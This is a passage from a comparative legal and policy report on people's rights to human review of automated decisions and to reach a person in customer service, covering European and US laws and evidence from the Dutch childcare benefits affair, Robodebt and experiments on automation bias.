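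German taxpayers can use a special field in the tax return to have an official look at their case. An official also steps in when the tax office's risk system flags a return or a random check selects it. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer explain that neither the social code nor the general administrative procedure act provides a comparable field. A person whose case is decided under those laws might therefore not know how to bring it to an official's attention.

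Scholars mostly regard a decision automated without an authorising law, in breach of section 35a, as unlawful but not void. It therefore stands until somebody challenges it, and even then the breach may be irrelevant. If the law required an official to exercise discretion and none did, the fault is more serious and the decision may be void.

Bavaria's Digital Act of 2022 does not limit full automation to decisions without discretion, but it requires authorities to check regularly that their decision-making algorithms are appropriate, objective and cost-effective. An authority that fully automates a procedure must also offer advice, information and hearings by non-digital means. Its contact details for personal advice must be easy to find and constantly available, though this does not guarantee that someone will answer. The act is unusual in requiring both checks on the system and access to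 a person in one binding text.

### Austria and Italy: a person who answers for the decision

Austrian law requires a written decision to carry a signature and name the person who approved it, which a program working alone cannot do. The Constitutional Court has accepted automated decisions if a specific law makes the competent authority accountable for them and waives the signature. Tax law does this by treating automated decisions as approved by the authority. Ferrari Zumbini notes that these rulings concerned programs with fixed rules, and that Austrians still dispute whether the same should hold for AI.

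A 2026 draft amendment would add provisions on automation to Austria's general administrative procedure law. Explanatory notes on the Austrian Parliament's website describe "no-stop" procedures, in which an authority starts and completes a case without an application. Austria already pays family allowance this way. Kneidinger and Lohninger (2026) commented on the draft for the digital rights group epicenter.works in *KI in der Verwaltung, Allgemeine Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz, Verwaltungsstrafgesetz, Änderung (89/ME)*. They welcomed the idea of a legal framework in principle.

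Few people would insist on seeing an officer before receiving money they are owed, but a no-stop program creates a problem for the people it misses. A family missing from the register has made no application and receives no refusal, so it has no decision to appeal. An office where it can ask a question may be more useful to this family than a right to review.

Italy's law has the strictest wording on AI. Article 14 of Law 132 of 2025 allows public authorities to use AI only in a supporting role and leaves the decision to a person "who remains solely responsible" for it. Read literally, the article bars any Italian authority from letting an AI system refuse Ana. The passages that Ferrari Zumbini quotes do not specify how long the responsible person must spend on her file, so a token signature might satisfy the article.

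### Finland: a free correction by a human

Finland's rules, in force since May 2023, are the clearest attempt to combine automation with human review. Its Administrative Procedure Act lets authorities automate a decision if the matter needs no case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that need it. The program must follow processing rules that people have drawn up from the applicable law, so authorities may not use a system that learns its own rules from past cases to make these decisions. Before using an automated procedure, the authority must formally adopt it and determine who is responsible for it.

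An authority may automate a refusal like Ana's only if she can demand a correction free of charge and a human decides on that demand. The authority must also tell her in the decision that it was automated. This addresses the weakness that the Defender of Rights found in France, because an applicant who knows that no official has seen her file has a reason to ask for an official to review it.

The Finnish law permits a mixed procedure that would suit Ana's city. An officer could decide whether an unusual payment counts as income, and the program could then calculate the benefit and send the letter. But the authority decides beforehand which circumstances require individual consideration. If nobody at the city had thought of back payments, the program would treat Ana's case as simple, and she would depend on the correction procedure.

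### The United Kingdom: permission by default

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR, including Article 22, as domestic law after leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the law previously prohibited solely automated decisions, with exceptions, and now permits them by default, subject to safeguards.

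Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and the rules apply to such decisions when they have a legal or similarly significant effect. Article 22B keeps a restriction on decisions based wholly or partly on special categories of data, such as health, ethnic origin or trade union membership. For all other significant decisions, Article 22C requires the organisation to inform the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D allows a minister to specify what counts as meaningful human involvement.

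Suppose Ana lives in Leeds. Under the old rules, the council needed a law that authorised the automated refusal. Now it needs no specific authorisation, provided it has a lawful ground for using her data. Her position after the refusal is much the same, because she can still ask for a person to reconsider it.

In practice, it may be hard to tell which decisions Article 22B covers. Ana's bank statement could show trade union dues or regular payments to a clinic. If the program only adds up wages, the council can argue that it did not base its decision on those entries. This would be harder to show if the program used a statistical model that draws on all her transactions. France has a similar problem because its exception also excludes sensitive data. The Defender of Rights warns that the CJEU has tended to interpret "sensitive data" broadly, including data that reveal something sensitive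 only indirectly.

The safeguards that apply after a decision have largely survived, but organisations no longer have to justify removing people from decisions before doing so. People who never complain lose most from this change. Sargeant and colleagues also point out that the right to meaningful information about a decision's logic now covers only decisions under Article 22C. If a council officer took a meaningful part in refusing Ana, she would lose that right along with the safeguards.

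Critics cited by Sargeant and colleagues fear that the Act will encourage token human involvement. The old Article 22 also did so, and the incentive may have been stronger then. An organisation without one of the three exceptions could not lawfully automate a decision fully, so it had more to gain from pretending that an employee had made it. A council can now admit that a decision was fully automated and still comply with the law. Much will depend on how demanding the test of human involvement is.

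The ICO's draft guidance currently sets a high standard for human involvement, but guidance only explains the law. If a minister used Article 22D to accept less, such as a quick look at a program's recommendation, the safeguards would no longer cover many decisions, even if organisations made them in the same way as before.

British public authorities also have duties under equality law, whether or not a human takes part in a decision. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had broken the public sector equality duty because it had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased by race or sex. The claimant did not have to prove that the software was biased. A council that bought Ana's program without asking how it treats different groups might be open to legal challenge on the same ground. The duty is to investigate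 the system and would not by itself get her refusal reconsidered.

### Charters and strategies

Some governments have stated the principles without making enforceable rules. Bremen's state constitution has included the statement that "man outranks technology and machines" since 1947. It is constitutional law, but it does not specify what an applicant may demand, and Ferrari Zumbini describes its importance as symbolic.

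Spain's Digital Rights Charter of July 2021 is far more specific. It recognises people's right to request human supervision and intervention, and to challenge AI decisions that affect their life or property. It reserves public authorities' discretionary decisions to people unless a law provides for automation with adequate guarantees. The government presented the charter as guidance without legal force, so Ana could quote it to a Spanish city but could not win a case with it alone.

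Cerrillo-i-Martínez explains in *The Legal Systems Selected for Comparison* that two binding Spanish rules, Law 40/2015 and a royal decree of 2021, define automated administrative action and set security and transparency standards for every level of government. The law defines it as action in which no civil servant has been directly involved. It does not settle how far authorities may automate decisions, and the regions differ. According to *Spain* (2026), Galicia requires its government to promote automated action, while Aragon rules it out where an authority must apply "subjective decision-making criteria". Someone in Ana's situation might therefore have her claim decided by a human in Zaragoza and by a program in Santiago, under the same national charter.

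Portugal's Charter of Human Rights in the Digital Age, also from 2021, is a binding statute, unlike the Spanish charter. Under Article 9, people must be told when an authority or company uses algorithms to make decisions that significantly affect them, and those decisions must be open to appeal and audit as provided in other laws. The article does not require a human to hear the appeal, whereas the Spanish charter provides for human involvement.

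National AI strategies are weaker still, because they mostly describe what a government intends to do. Norway's 2020 strategy proposed giving individuals a right not to be subject to automated processing when the decision significantly affects them. The proposal mentions no exceptions, but a Norwegian court would apply those in the GDPR, which also applies in Norway. Denmark's 2019 strategy lists self-determination and dignity among six ethical principles. Officials can consider these principles when they buy a system, but an applicant cannot sue if officials depart from them.

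### The American Blueprint

The *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which the White House published in October 2022, gives the most detailed description of a human alternative, though it never had legal force. Under its fifth principle, on human alternatives, consideration and fallback, people should be able to opt out of an automated system "where appropriate" and have access to a person who can "quickly consider and remedy" their problems. A helpline would not meet this standard if its staff could not change anything.

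The three terms cover different situations. A *human alternative* lets someone avoid the system from the start. The Blueprint cites Colorado, where applicants for unemployment benefits needed a smartphone to prove their identity, and many without one could not get their money. *Human consideration* is close to review, and *fallback* is what people turn to when the system fails. In another example, doctors refused a patient pain medication because hospital software had confused her record with her dog's. She found out what had gone wrong, but the doctors were afraid to override the system.

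The White House also recommended that when a reviewer agrees with the applicant, the new decision should reach every part of the automated system, and the organisation should undo the consequences of the old one and prevent the same error from recurring. If an officer corrected Ana's income, the city would also have to cancel any debt notice that another department had sent because of the refusal. In sensitive areas such as criminal justice and health, the White House said automated systems should not intervene directly in high-risk situations without human consideration. It also said organisations should publish how often people ask for a human and how long they wait, which would help reveal whether helplines are being answered.

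Some of the protections in the US Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights already existed in law. At least 24 states let voters correct a postal ballot when signature-matching software or an official rejects it, and some federal courts have held that the constitution requires this. Where no such law existed, the Blueprint depended on agencies and companies choosing to follow it.

The Blueprint gained some influence over federal agencies. According to Ferrari Zumbini, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and a March 2024 memorandum from the White House budget office created a risk management system for agencies, which referred to the Blueprint. The Trump administration then revoked this framework in favour of competitiveness and deregulation. Congress had never enacted the Blueprint, so ending its influence did not require a vote there. The Blueprint remains on an archive site, labelled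 "historical material".

### Ban, permission and declaration

These rules follow three broad approaches. The table leaves out Italy, whose law keeps AI in a supporting role, and Portugal, whose charter relies on other statutes for its remedies.

| Approach | Example | Needed before automating | Available to the person afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban with exceptions | France | Rules set by people; no sensitive data | An appeal not decided by the algorithm alone |
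| Ban with exceptions | Germany, section 35a | An authorising law; no discretion | An ordinary appeal |
| Permission with safeguards | Finland | No need for individual consideration, or an official who has dealt with it | A free correction by a human |
| Permission with safeguards | United Kingdom | No specific authorisation, unless the decision uses special categories of data | Human intervention on request |
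| Declaration without remedy | Spain's charter, US Blueprint | Nothing enforceable | Nothing enforceable |

France starts from a ban and Finland from permission, but these labels can mislead, because both countries end up with programs that apply rules written by people, and both send disputed decisions to a human. A Finnish applicant may be better protected than a French one if her authority explains the correction procedure more clearly. Germany's section 35a differs more in substance because it reserves some decisions for humans, even when the applicant would never have complained.

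A declaration can still matter to lawmakers, who may turn its wording into a statute, and to officials who want a reason to keep a service counter open. It does little for a person with a deadline. Finland's plain correction procedure is more useful to someone whose rent is due on Friday than the American Blueprint, although the Blueprint describes the help that person needs much better.

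## Customer service laws that let people reach a person

Human contact has become an enforceable right mainly in consumer law, although platform workers in the EU also have a right to a contact person. Since 2023 the EU, Spain and California have each passed laws that let customers dealing with a machine insist on a person. Lawmakers mostly had everyday problems in mind, such as a wrong charge or a missed delivery, so several of the laws specify when somebody must answer but are vague about what that person must be able to do.

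### Buying financial services online in the EU

*Directive (EU) 2023/2673* (2023) covers financial services that consumers buy at a distance, such as through a website or an app. It defines financial services as banking, credit, insurance, personal pensions, investments and payments. Member states had to apply it from 19 June 2026.

Suppose Ana wants to open a savings account on a bank's website. She asks the site's chatbot whether she would lose interest if she withdrew the money early, and it twice sends her the same page of conditions. Under Article 16d, in the text published by the Council of the EU, she can request and obtain "human intervention" before she signs. The employee must speak the language in which the bank provided its information about the contract. The directive's preamble adds that this help should be free and available during the bank's business hours, but there is no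 deadline in minutes or hours for providing it.

The employee's task is to explain the product, including the price, the main features and what would happen if Ana missed a payment, well enough for her to judge whether it suits her. The employee does not need the power to change the terms, so "human intervention" requires less here than it does under the GDPR.

Once Ana has signed, she can ask for a person only "in justified cases". The preamble suggests that these include renewals, major difficulties and questions about the terms, provided the request does not place an undue burden on the company. A customer whose account the bank has frozen would have a good argument that this is a major difficulty, but she would have to make it to the bank, possibly through the chatbot.

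The widest exception covers financial products that have their own EU rules on explanations. Only those rules apply to these products, however brief the rules are. The preamble gives the laws on mortgages, investment services and insurance sales as examples. The right to reach a person therefore covers only the remaining financial products, and it may not help someone taking out a mortgage.

The bank has to prove that it explained the contract adequately, which helps a customer who kept no record of the chat. Each country sets its own penalties. The directive requires countries to allow fines when national authorities act together against a company across borders, but does not fix an amount.

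### Consumer credit

A separate law, the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, covers consumer loans, and member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026. Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series* mentions it alongside the distance-selling rules as a law that guarantees human intervention, but it gives borrowers considerably more than those rules do. If a lender uses automated processing of borrowers' data to assess whether they can repay, they may ask a person for a clear explanation, give their view, and request a review of both the assessment and the loan decision.

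Under full human review, if a bank's program refused Ana a loan because it wrongly counted a single dental bill as a monthly expense, she could send the bank the bill and ask for a new decision. The bank would have to reconsider her case, though it could still refuse the loan.

Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the right also applies when automated processing was only part of the assessment. A lender therefore cannot avoid it by having an employee sign the refusal, a tactic that worried the CJEU in its judgment on credit scores.

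### The rest of the EU market, and Spain

Outside finance, EU consumers have no general right to insist on dealing with a person when a company uses a chatbot. The Commission's review of consumer law found this gap, according to LexisNexis' *EU consumer law and AI chatbots* (2025). The Commission has been planning a Digital Fairness Act to update online consumer protection, but in June 2025 it was still unclear whether and how the act would address human contact.

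Spain's Law 10/2025, of 26 December 2025, bars large companies and providers of basic services such as energy and telecommunications from relying on automated answering alone. A customer who telephones can ask for a person, and the company must answer 95% of such calls within three minutes on average. It must also resolve most complaints within 15 working days. Companies have until the end of December 2026 to adapt, and consumer authorities can fine those that do not comply.

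A percentage target for waiting times is crude, since a company with 10,000 calls a month could keep 500 people waiting much longer and still meet it. But an inspector can check compliance against a telephone log without asking what the company intended.

### California's 15 minutes

California's governor signed Assembly Bill 1609, the Right to Human Customer Service Act, on 28 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), applies to private businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue across the United States. It protects people whose account address is in California and covers goods and paid services, but not services that offer a free option.

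The bill, titled "Customer service chatbots", forbids companies to pass a chatbot off as a human. It also requires them to provide a person whenever a customer asks for one, and this duty applies to every channel they use for customer service, including telephone menus. Companies must recognise an ordinary request, whether the customer speaks it, types it or chooses it from a menu.

During business hours, the company must then make a "good faith effort" either to connect the customer to a human agent within 15 minutes or to offer a specific appointment within one business day. The company chooses between these options, but an earlier draft, described in an analysis for the California Assembly, would have let the customer choose after hearing an estimate of the wait. The customer could also have chosen between text, email and telephone.

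Once an agent has answered, the company must try to keep any further wait to 15 minutes and the total wait, including queues for escalation, to an hour. The 15-minute limit does not apply to requests by email, web form or voicemail. Pharmacies may instead return a call within one business hour. A company that offers no telephone service when the law takes effect does not have to start one, as long as customers can reach a person promptly another way.

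The law exempts credit reporting agencies entirely and hospitals in communications about care, appointments or bills. It also exempts telephone and water services that comply with the state utility regulator's own service rules. Doctorow (2026), in *Californians have the legal right to bypass customer service chatbots*, calls the exempt sectors "the worst offenders" and counts utilities in general among them. That is too broad, because the law does not exempt electricity or gas companies as such.

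A company that breaks the law faces a penalty of up to $5,000 for the first violation and $10,000 for each later one. Only a public prosecutor can bring a case, so customers cannot sue. Doctorow points out that customers may break California law themselves if they secretly record a call to prove how long they waited.

### A duty to try

The successive versions in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) show that the bill first required companies to provide a person within five minutes. Legislators extended the limit to 15 minutes, then required only a "good faith effort" to meet it, and finally added an appointment as an alternative.

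The law as passed only requires a company's practices to be "commercially reasonable and practicable" and "designed and intended to achieve compliance", so a company may owe nothing even if callers wait too long. Suppose an insurer writes to its customers about higher premiums, and the next morning 240 callers wait 40 minutes for a person without being offered an appointment. The insurer would probably pass if it had studied the calls after its last such letter and brought in extra staff, but it would have a harder time if it knew these letters double the number of calls and scheduled only its usual team. If the law required companies to achieve compliance, and if each late answer counted as a separate violation, the maximum penalty would be $2,395,000.

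The prosecutor therefore has to look at forecasts, staffing plans and instructions. The caller cannot see any of these and knows only that the wait was 40 minutes. Uber's drivers had a similar problem, and in their case the Amsterdam court expected the company to supply the facts. AB 1609 does not require companies to publish their waiting times, so a prosecutor may have little to start from except complaints.

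Business groups wanted the duty to be even looser. In *AB 1609 (Zbur) Customer Service Chatbots* (2026), a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and other associations, they asked legislators to delete "designed and intended to achieve compliance" because it would require courts to examine a company's intentions. The legislature kept the phrase, which requires a company at least to aim for 15 minutes. Otherwise, a company could argue that half-hour waits are commercially reasonable because they are normal in its industry.

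Some leniency is reasonable, since no company can predict every rush of calls. But the Act already excuses failures caused by emergencies, outages and unforeseen events beyond a company's control. It also protects companies that acted in good faith, even when nothing extraordinary happened.

### Objections and replies

The business groups objected mainly to the time limits, arguing that they push agents to hurry, which leads to mistakes and lapses in data security, and that companies need to put urgent calls, such as those about suspected fraud, ahead of routine ones. A company might also have to employ enough people for its busiest hour all day. The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) had similarly objected that the five-minute version was too rigid.

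The appointment option addresses much of this problem. A company that receives 400 requests on Monday morning and 100 in the afternoon can book some of the morning's callers into the afternoon and take the fraud cases first. Agents may still hurry because the limits on later waits still apply, but the law does not limit the length of a conversation.

InternetWorks, an association of online companies, argued that offering a chatbot to a few users could oblige a company to provide human support for everyone, including users of free services, and that companies might then replace the chatbot with a page of frequently asked questions. It also considered secure online tools safer than the telephone for checking identity. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) quotes these objections at length. The bill's final text addresses the objection about human support by excluding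 services that have a free option. It largely addresses the objection about identity checks by letting companies without a telephone line continue to operate without one.

Supporters replied that a company using a chatbot saves a salary while a customer spends an hour on something that a person could have settled in five minutes. A communications workers' union sponsored the bill, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur's *Zbur Bill Guaranteeing Access to Human Customer Service Passes Assembly* (2026). The union has an interest in call centre jobs, but that does not make the complaint wrong. Doctorow adds that the bill would not harm companies with good chatbots, since customers will choose the chatbots freely.

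The committee also cites a survey of 594 consumers by a company whose head wrote about it in Forbes. In it, 81% would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. Only 16% of that group, or about 13% of everyone surveyed, were willing to wait 11 minutes or more. The survey therefore supports a right to reach a person better than it supports the law's 15-minute deadline. Many customers might give up before the deadline, and a company that wanted its staff to talk to fewer customers could take advantage of that by making them wait.

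Software suppliers have started to prepare. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building transfers to a person into their AI products. Zendesk has also stopped charging for conversations that a human finishes.

### Other American laws

New York City proposed a rule in October 2026 that would apply to any company doing business in the city whose customer service communication is entirely or almost entirely automated, according to *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* (Sundaram, 2026). These companies would have to let customers talk to a person. Their automated systems would also have to help in a "reasonable and timely manner", without repeatedly sending people back to useless menus or giving them wrong information. California's law contains no such standard for the chatbot.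 New York's fines would be much lower than California's, at $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for any after that.

The city scheduled a public hearing for 19 November. Its administration called the rule the first of its kind in the country, but that claim seems to conflict with a law California's governor had signed three weeks earlier. Sundaram found few if any state laws aimed specifically at customer service chatbots, although legislators in 37 states had introduced more than 120 bills on chatbots of all kinds.

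Most enacted state chatbot laws concern disclosure and safety. Maine's, for example, requires a company to disclose that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable consumer could be misled, according to Wiley Connect's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*. A customer in Maine who learns that she is talking to a machine may still have no way to reach a person.

Rules for single industries can be older and stricter. New York State's *N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. tit. 16 § 890.90* requires cable television companies to have trained representatives available to callers during normal business hours. If someone calls at night and reaches a machine, a trained person must respond the next business day.

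Federal efforts have so far failed. In August 2024 the Biden administration announced that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau would begin work on a rule letting customers reach a person by pressing a single button. The consumer advocate Elliott (2026) writes in *Every customer should have the right to reach a human* that the bureau never proposed one. In 2025 two senators introduced a bill that would let callers ask for a transfer to a call centre in the United States, but Congress has not passed it.

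### Whether these laws reach serious situations

Whether AB 1609 applies depends on a company's revenue, not on how serious the customer's problem is, so a customer with a late parcel has the same right as one who cannot access her savings. This spares people from having to argue that their problem is bad enough. Zbur defended the bill with fairly serious examples, including housing, utilities and health care, and the unions that supported it mentioned people who could not reach a pharmacist. But the hospital exemption excludes a large part of health care, and the Act does not apply to public authorities.

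It is also unclear how much authority the person who answers must have. The Act defines a customer service agent only as a human who provides customer service or support. The business groups asked whether any live representative would satisfy the 15-minute rule or only one who could resolve the problem. The final text does not address this directly, but under its plain wording any agent is enough. Suppose a bank freezes a Californian's account on suspicion of fraud, and an agent answers her call after four minutes but says only the security team can lift the freeze. The bank has met the deadline. If it then transfers her, the waiting counts towards the one-hour limit, but nobody she reaches has to have the power to unfreeze the account.

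Elliott describes a similar case in which the customer never reached a person. Hackers took $125 from Amy Pollick's PayPal account, and the company's automated assistant offered to connect her to a human. She typed "Yes", and it repeated the offer, four times in all. A right to human contact would have let her get past the assistant. It is less certain that AB 1609 would give a Californian in her position that right, because a company might argue that an account without a subscription is a free service. Even with the right, she would still have needed to reach someone who could investigate the theft.

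Other state laws do require a person with power over the outcome, but only for listed decisions. Elliott contrasts Pollick's treatment with health insurance rules, under which a human would have had to approve a refusal to pay for knee surgery.

| Law | Situation covered | What the person must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| California, AB 1609 | Any request for an agent at a large private business | Provide customer service |
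| New York City, proposed rule | Mostly automated customer service | Talk to the customer |
| California, Physicians Make Decisions Act | A health plan's refusal of care | Make the decision, as a licensed provider |
| Georgia, from 2027 | A health insurer's refusal of treatment | Review and approve the refusal before it goes out |
| Colorado, SB 26-189, from January 2027 | An algorithm's adverse decision in a consequential matter | Overturn the decision |

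Utah has passed a health insurance law similar to Georgia's. From 2027, California's privacy rules will require a business that uses automated systems for significant decisions to let consumers opt out, unless it offers them an appeal to a human who can overturn the result. Elliott sees this exception as a loophole for companies. It may also encourage companies to offer the appeals that wrongly refused people need, since running an appeal is probably cheaper than keeping a manual procedure for everyone who opts out.

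A customer whose money has disappeared may be unable to get it back under either kind of law. She may have no decision for Colorado's reviewer to overturn, and the agent who has to take her call in California may be unable to fix the problem. A representative without authority can still explain what happened, record the customer's account and find out who is responsible, and some people value being heard by a person for its own sake. But a customer whose rent is due needs a promise that somebody with authority will act, and by when. Of the consumer laws described here, the Consumer Credit Directive comes closest to combining the two kinds of protection, because it lets a borrower put her case to a person and also demand a new decision.

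None of these customer service laws covers Ana's application for housing benefit, because a city that pays benefits is not selling her anything. If she lives in Spain, her telephone company will soon have to let her speak to a person about a €12 charge, usually within three minutes. She depends on the GDPR and her country's rules for public authorities when the city refuses her benefit, even though she may lose the flat as a result.

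## Evidence on whether human review corrects errors

A right to review helps Ana only if the reviewer notices that her €900 was a one-off payment. In welfare scandals in the Netherlands and Australia, checks by staff failed to protect very large numbers of people. Researchers have also found in experiments that a person who checks a machine's output can add mistakes as well as remove them.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

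The Dutch state pays parents part of the cost of childcare in advance and works out the final amount later. From 2013 to 2019 the benefits office, then part of the tax administration, used a risk classification model to choose which applications for childcare and rent benefits staff should check by hand. The model scored each application on a range of indicators, and staff reviewed the highest-scoring ones every month. According to the Eerste Kamer's *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a report for the upper house of the Dutch parliament, staff, and never the model, decided whether anyone was entitled to a benefit.

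Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), which relies on an investigation by the Dutch data protection authority, reports that the staff received no information about why an application had a high score. A reviewer who opened Ana's file would have known that it resembled earlier applications that contained mistakes, but not whether to check her rent, her wages or something else. The model used Dutch citizenship as a risk factor and gave higher scores to applicants who were not citizens. In July 2020 the authority ruled that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The benefits office permanently stopped using the model that month.

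Staff reviewed nearly 93,000 applications that the model had selected, about 67,000 of them for rent benefit and 26,000 for childcare. They reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70% of cases. They raised it in almost 6,000, according to a letter from the finance ministry, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2023).

These figures might mean that the model was good at finding mistakes or that the reviewers were very strict. An earlier letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, supports the second explanation. Until the end of 2019, staff could stop a family's childcare benefit and reclaim what it had already received because some information was missing or the parents had not paid a small part of their own contribution. Amnesty International found that the tax authorities also assumed intent or gross negligence, without checking, if staff had labelled a parent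 a fraudster and the debt was over €3,000. The parent then had to repay everything at once.

A reviewer could therefore read the whole file and still ruin the family, because the office's interpretation of the law required it. Review works much better against factual errors than against harsh rules. In Ana's case, for example, the program misreads her income, and an attentive officer would see that.

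The benefits office later examined whether its staff had been harsher on people selected by the model. It compared 1,200 files selected by the model with 1,200 from other checks and found no sign of this. Reviewers had tried to telephone the applicant or someone else involved, such as the childcare provider, in 140 of the model's files and 83 of the others. The finding offers limited reassurance, because the study did not assess whether any decision was right and one of its two comparison groups turned out to be unsuitable. Staff could also have treated both groups equally badly, and in both they made most decisions without trying to speak to anybody.

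The model accounts for only part of the affair. By mid-2021, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims, but the authorities have recognised only about 5,500 of the more than 80,000 people the model selected as victims. Officials themselves also chose people to investigate. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, for instance, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

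The government resigned over the affair in January 2021, having promised every wrongly accused parent at least €30,000. The state had assessed nearly all the parents' claims by the start of 2026, according to 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), but many parents are still waiting for further compensation. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that the foundation handling most of these cases completes about 300 a month. It would need to complete at least 675 a month for the government to make everyone an offer by the end of 2027. In November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent, according to a parliamentary question by van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

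The compensation scheme seems to have made many mistakes in the opposite direction. Seven people closely involved in the assessments told the newspaper NRC that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). At €30,000 or more each, that comes to at least €600 million. The parents may keep the money, but the extra cases delayed help for actual victims.

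### Robodebt

In the Netherlands a person checked every application the model selected, whereas Australia's Robodebt scheme largely removed people from the calculation of debts. From 2016 to 2019 the welfare agency Centrelink compared benefit recipients' reported income with tax office records and sent debt notices to people whose figures did not match.

Robodebt's main fault was that it often calculated fortnightly income by dividing a year's total by 26. Benefits depended on what someone earned in each fortnight, but the tax records covered the whole year. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly reports no income for the other half. The program spreads her A$26,000 evenly across the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, and calculates a debt for the fortnights when she was on benefits. Officers had previously investigated such differences, for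 example by asking the employer. Under Robodebt the recipient had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips that were years old.

Some employees were still formally responsible for checking the notices. The EDPS reports that many sent them on without a proper review because managers set targets for the number of notices, not their accuracy. The employees could recognise a false debt and had the power to stop it, but doing so made it harder to meet their targets.

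When Australia's Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, the judge said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government agreed to refund the money and pay A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 agreed to pay a further A$475 million. A Royal Commission, the country's most powerful form of public inquiry, called the scheme "crude and cruel" in its 2023 report.

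Individual review was a poor remedy for this fault because every debt based on averaging came from the same wrong method. An officer who understood why one of these debts was wrong had a reason to stop the program. Cancelling debts only for people who complained would have left everyone else to pay.

### Automation bias and selective adherence

Psychologists attribute some failures of review to *automation bias*. People with this bias may ignore evidence against a machine's output. They may also fail to look for such evidence, because the machine has already given an answer. The EDPS cites research from aviation suggesting that time pressure makes the bias worse.

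*Selective adherence* is the tendency to follow advice that fits one's existing beliefs about a group of people and to question advice that does not. An officer might accept a fraud warning about a foreign applicant but double-check an identical warning about a neighbour. Unlike automation bias, which lets through all kinds of errors, selective adherence mainly lets through errors that match the reviewer's prejudices.

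In two medical experiments described by the EDPS, wrong advice misled professionals. In a 2023 experiment, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their experience. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients, and they chose less accurately when a program gave them a wrong recommendation with a brief, easily understood explanation. A reason for each score might therefore have helped the Dutch reviewers less than one would expect, because a plausible reason can make a bad score more convincing.

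Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no automation bias in administrative decisions. Their *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested whether people followed advice from an algorithm more closely than the same advice from a human expert. The 605 participants in the first experiment and the 904 in the second did not. In the second experiment, people were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a group, equally so whether it came from the algorithm or the expert.

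For their third experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc recruited 1,345 civil servants shortly after the benefits affair had become a national scandal. The civil servants showed neither bias. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more aware of discrimination, in which case the effect may fade as people forget it. The test for automation bias compared trust in an algorithm with trust in an expert, so participants may still have trusted both too much.

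### Recruiters and bankers with a biased adviser

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe their experiment at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. The experiment tested whether professionals can tell fair advice from discriminatory advice.

The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany as "applicants". The applicants added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, and played a game in which they received a loan and decided how much to pay back. The researchers then trained programs to predict from personal details who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. A "fair" version left out both details.

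In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. A third had no AI, a third had the fair program and a third had the generic one. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen performed. The researchers told users of the generic program that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, professionals using the generic program followed its advice as often as those using the fair program. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women. Those using the fair program did not show this tendency, while those using the generic program discriminated against women and Italians. The fair program did not remove bias about nationality.

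The professionals overrode the programs very often, but not when doing so would have helped. Even when a program clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. They lost most of the benefit of the predictions and still picked up some of the bias. How often reviewers disagree with a program is therefore a poor measure of whether they protect the people affected.

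Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that people overrode the fair program partly to suit their own preferences. They also found that those preferences influenced choices just as much without AI, so the programs did not make people more prejudiced. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. The EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the study for policymakers, warns that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination.

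The choices were artificial because the professionals saw six characteristics in a table and could not meet anyone. The programs were also small models trained on data from 528 people. The experiment is good evidence that a warning and a veto are not enough to filter out bias, but it does not show how well recruiters would supervise the much more capable systems of late 2026.

### People and AI together

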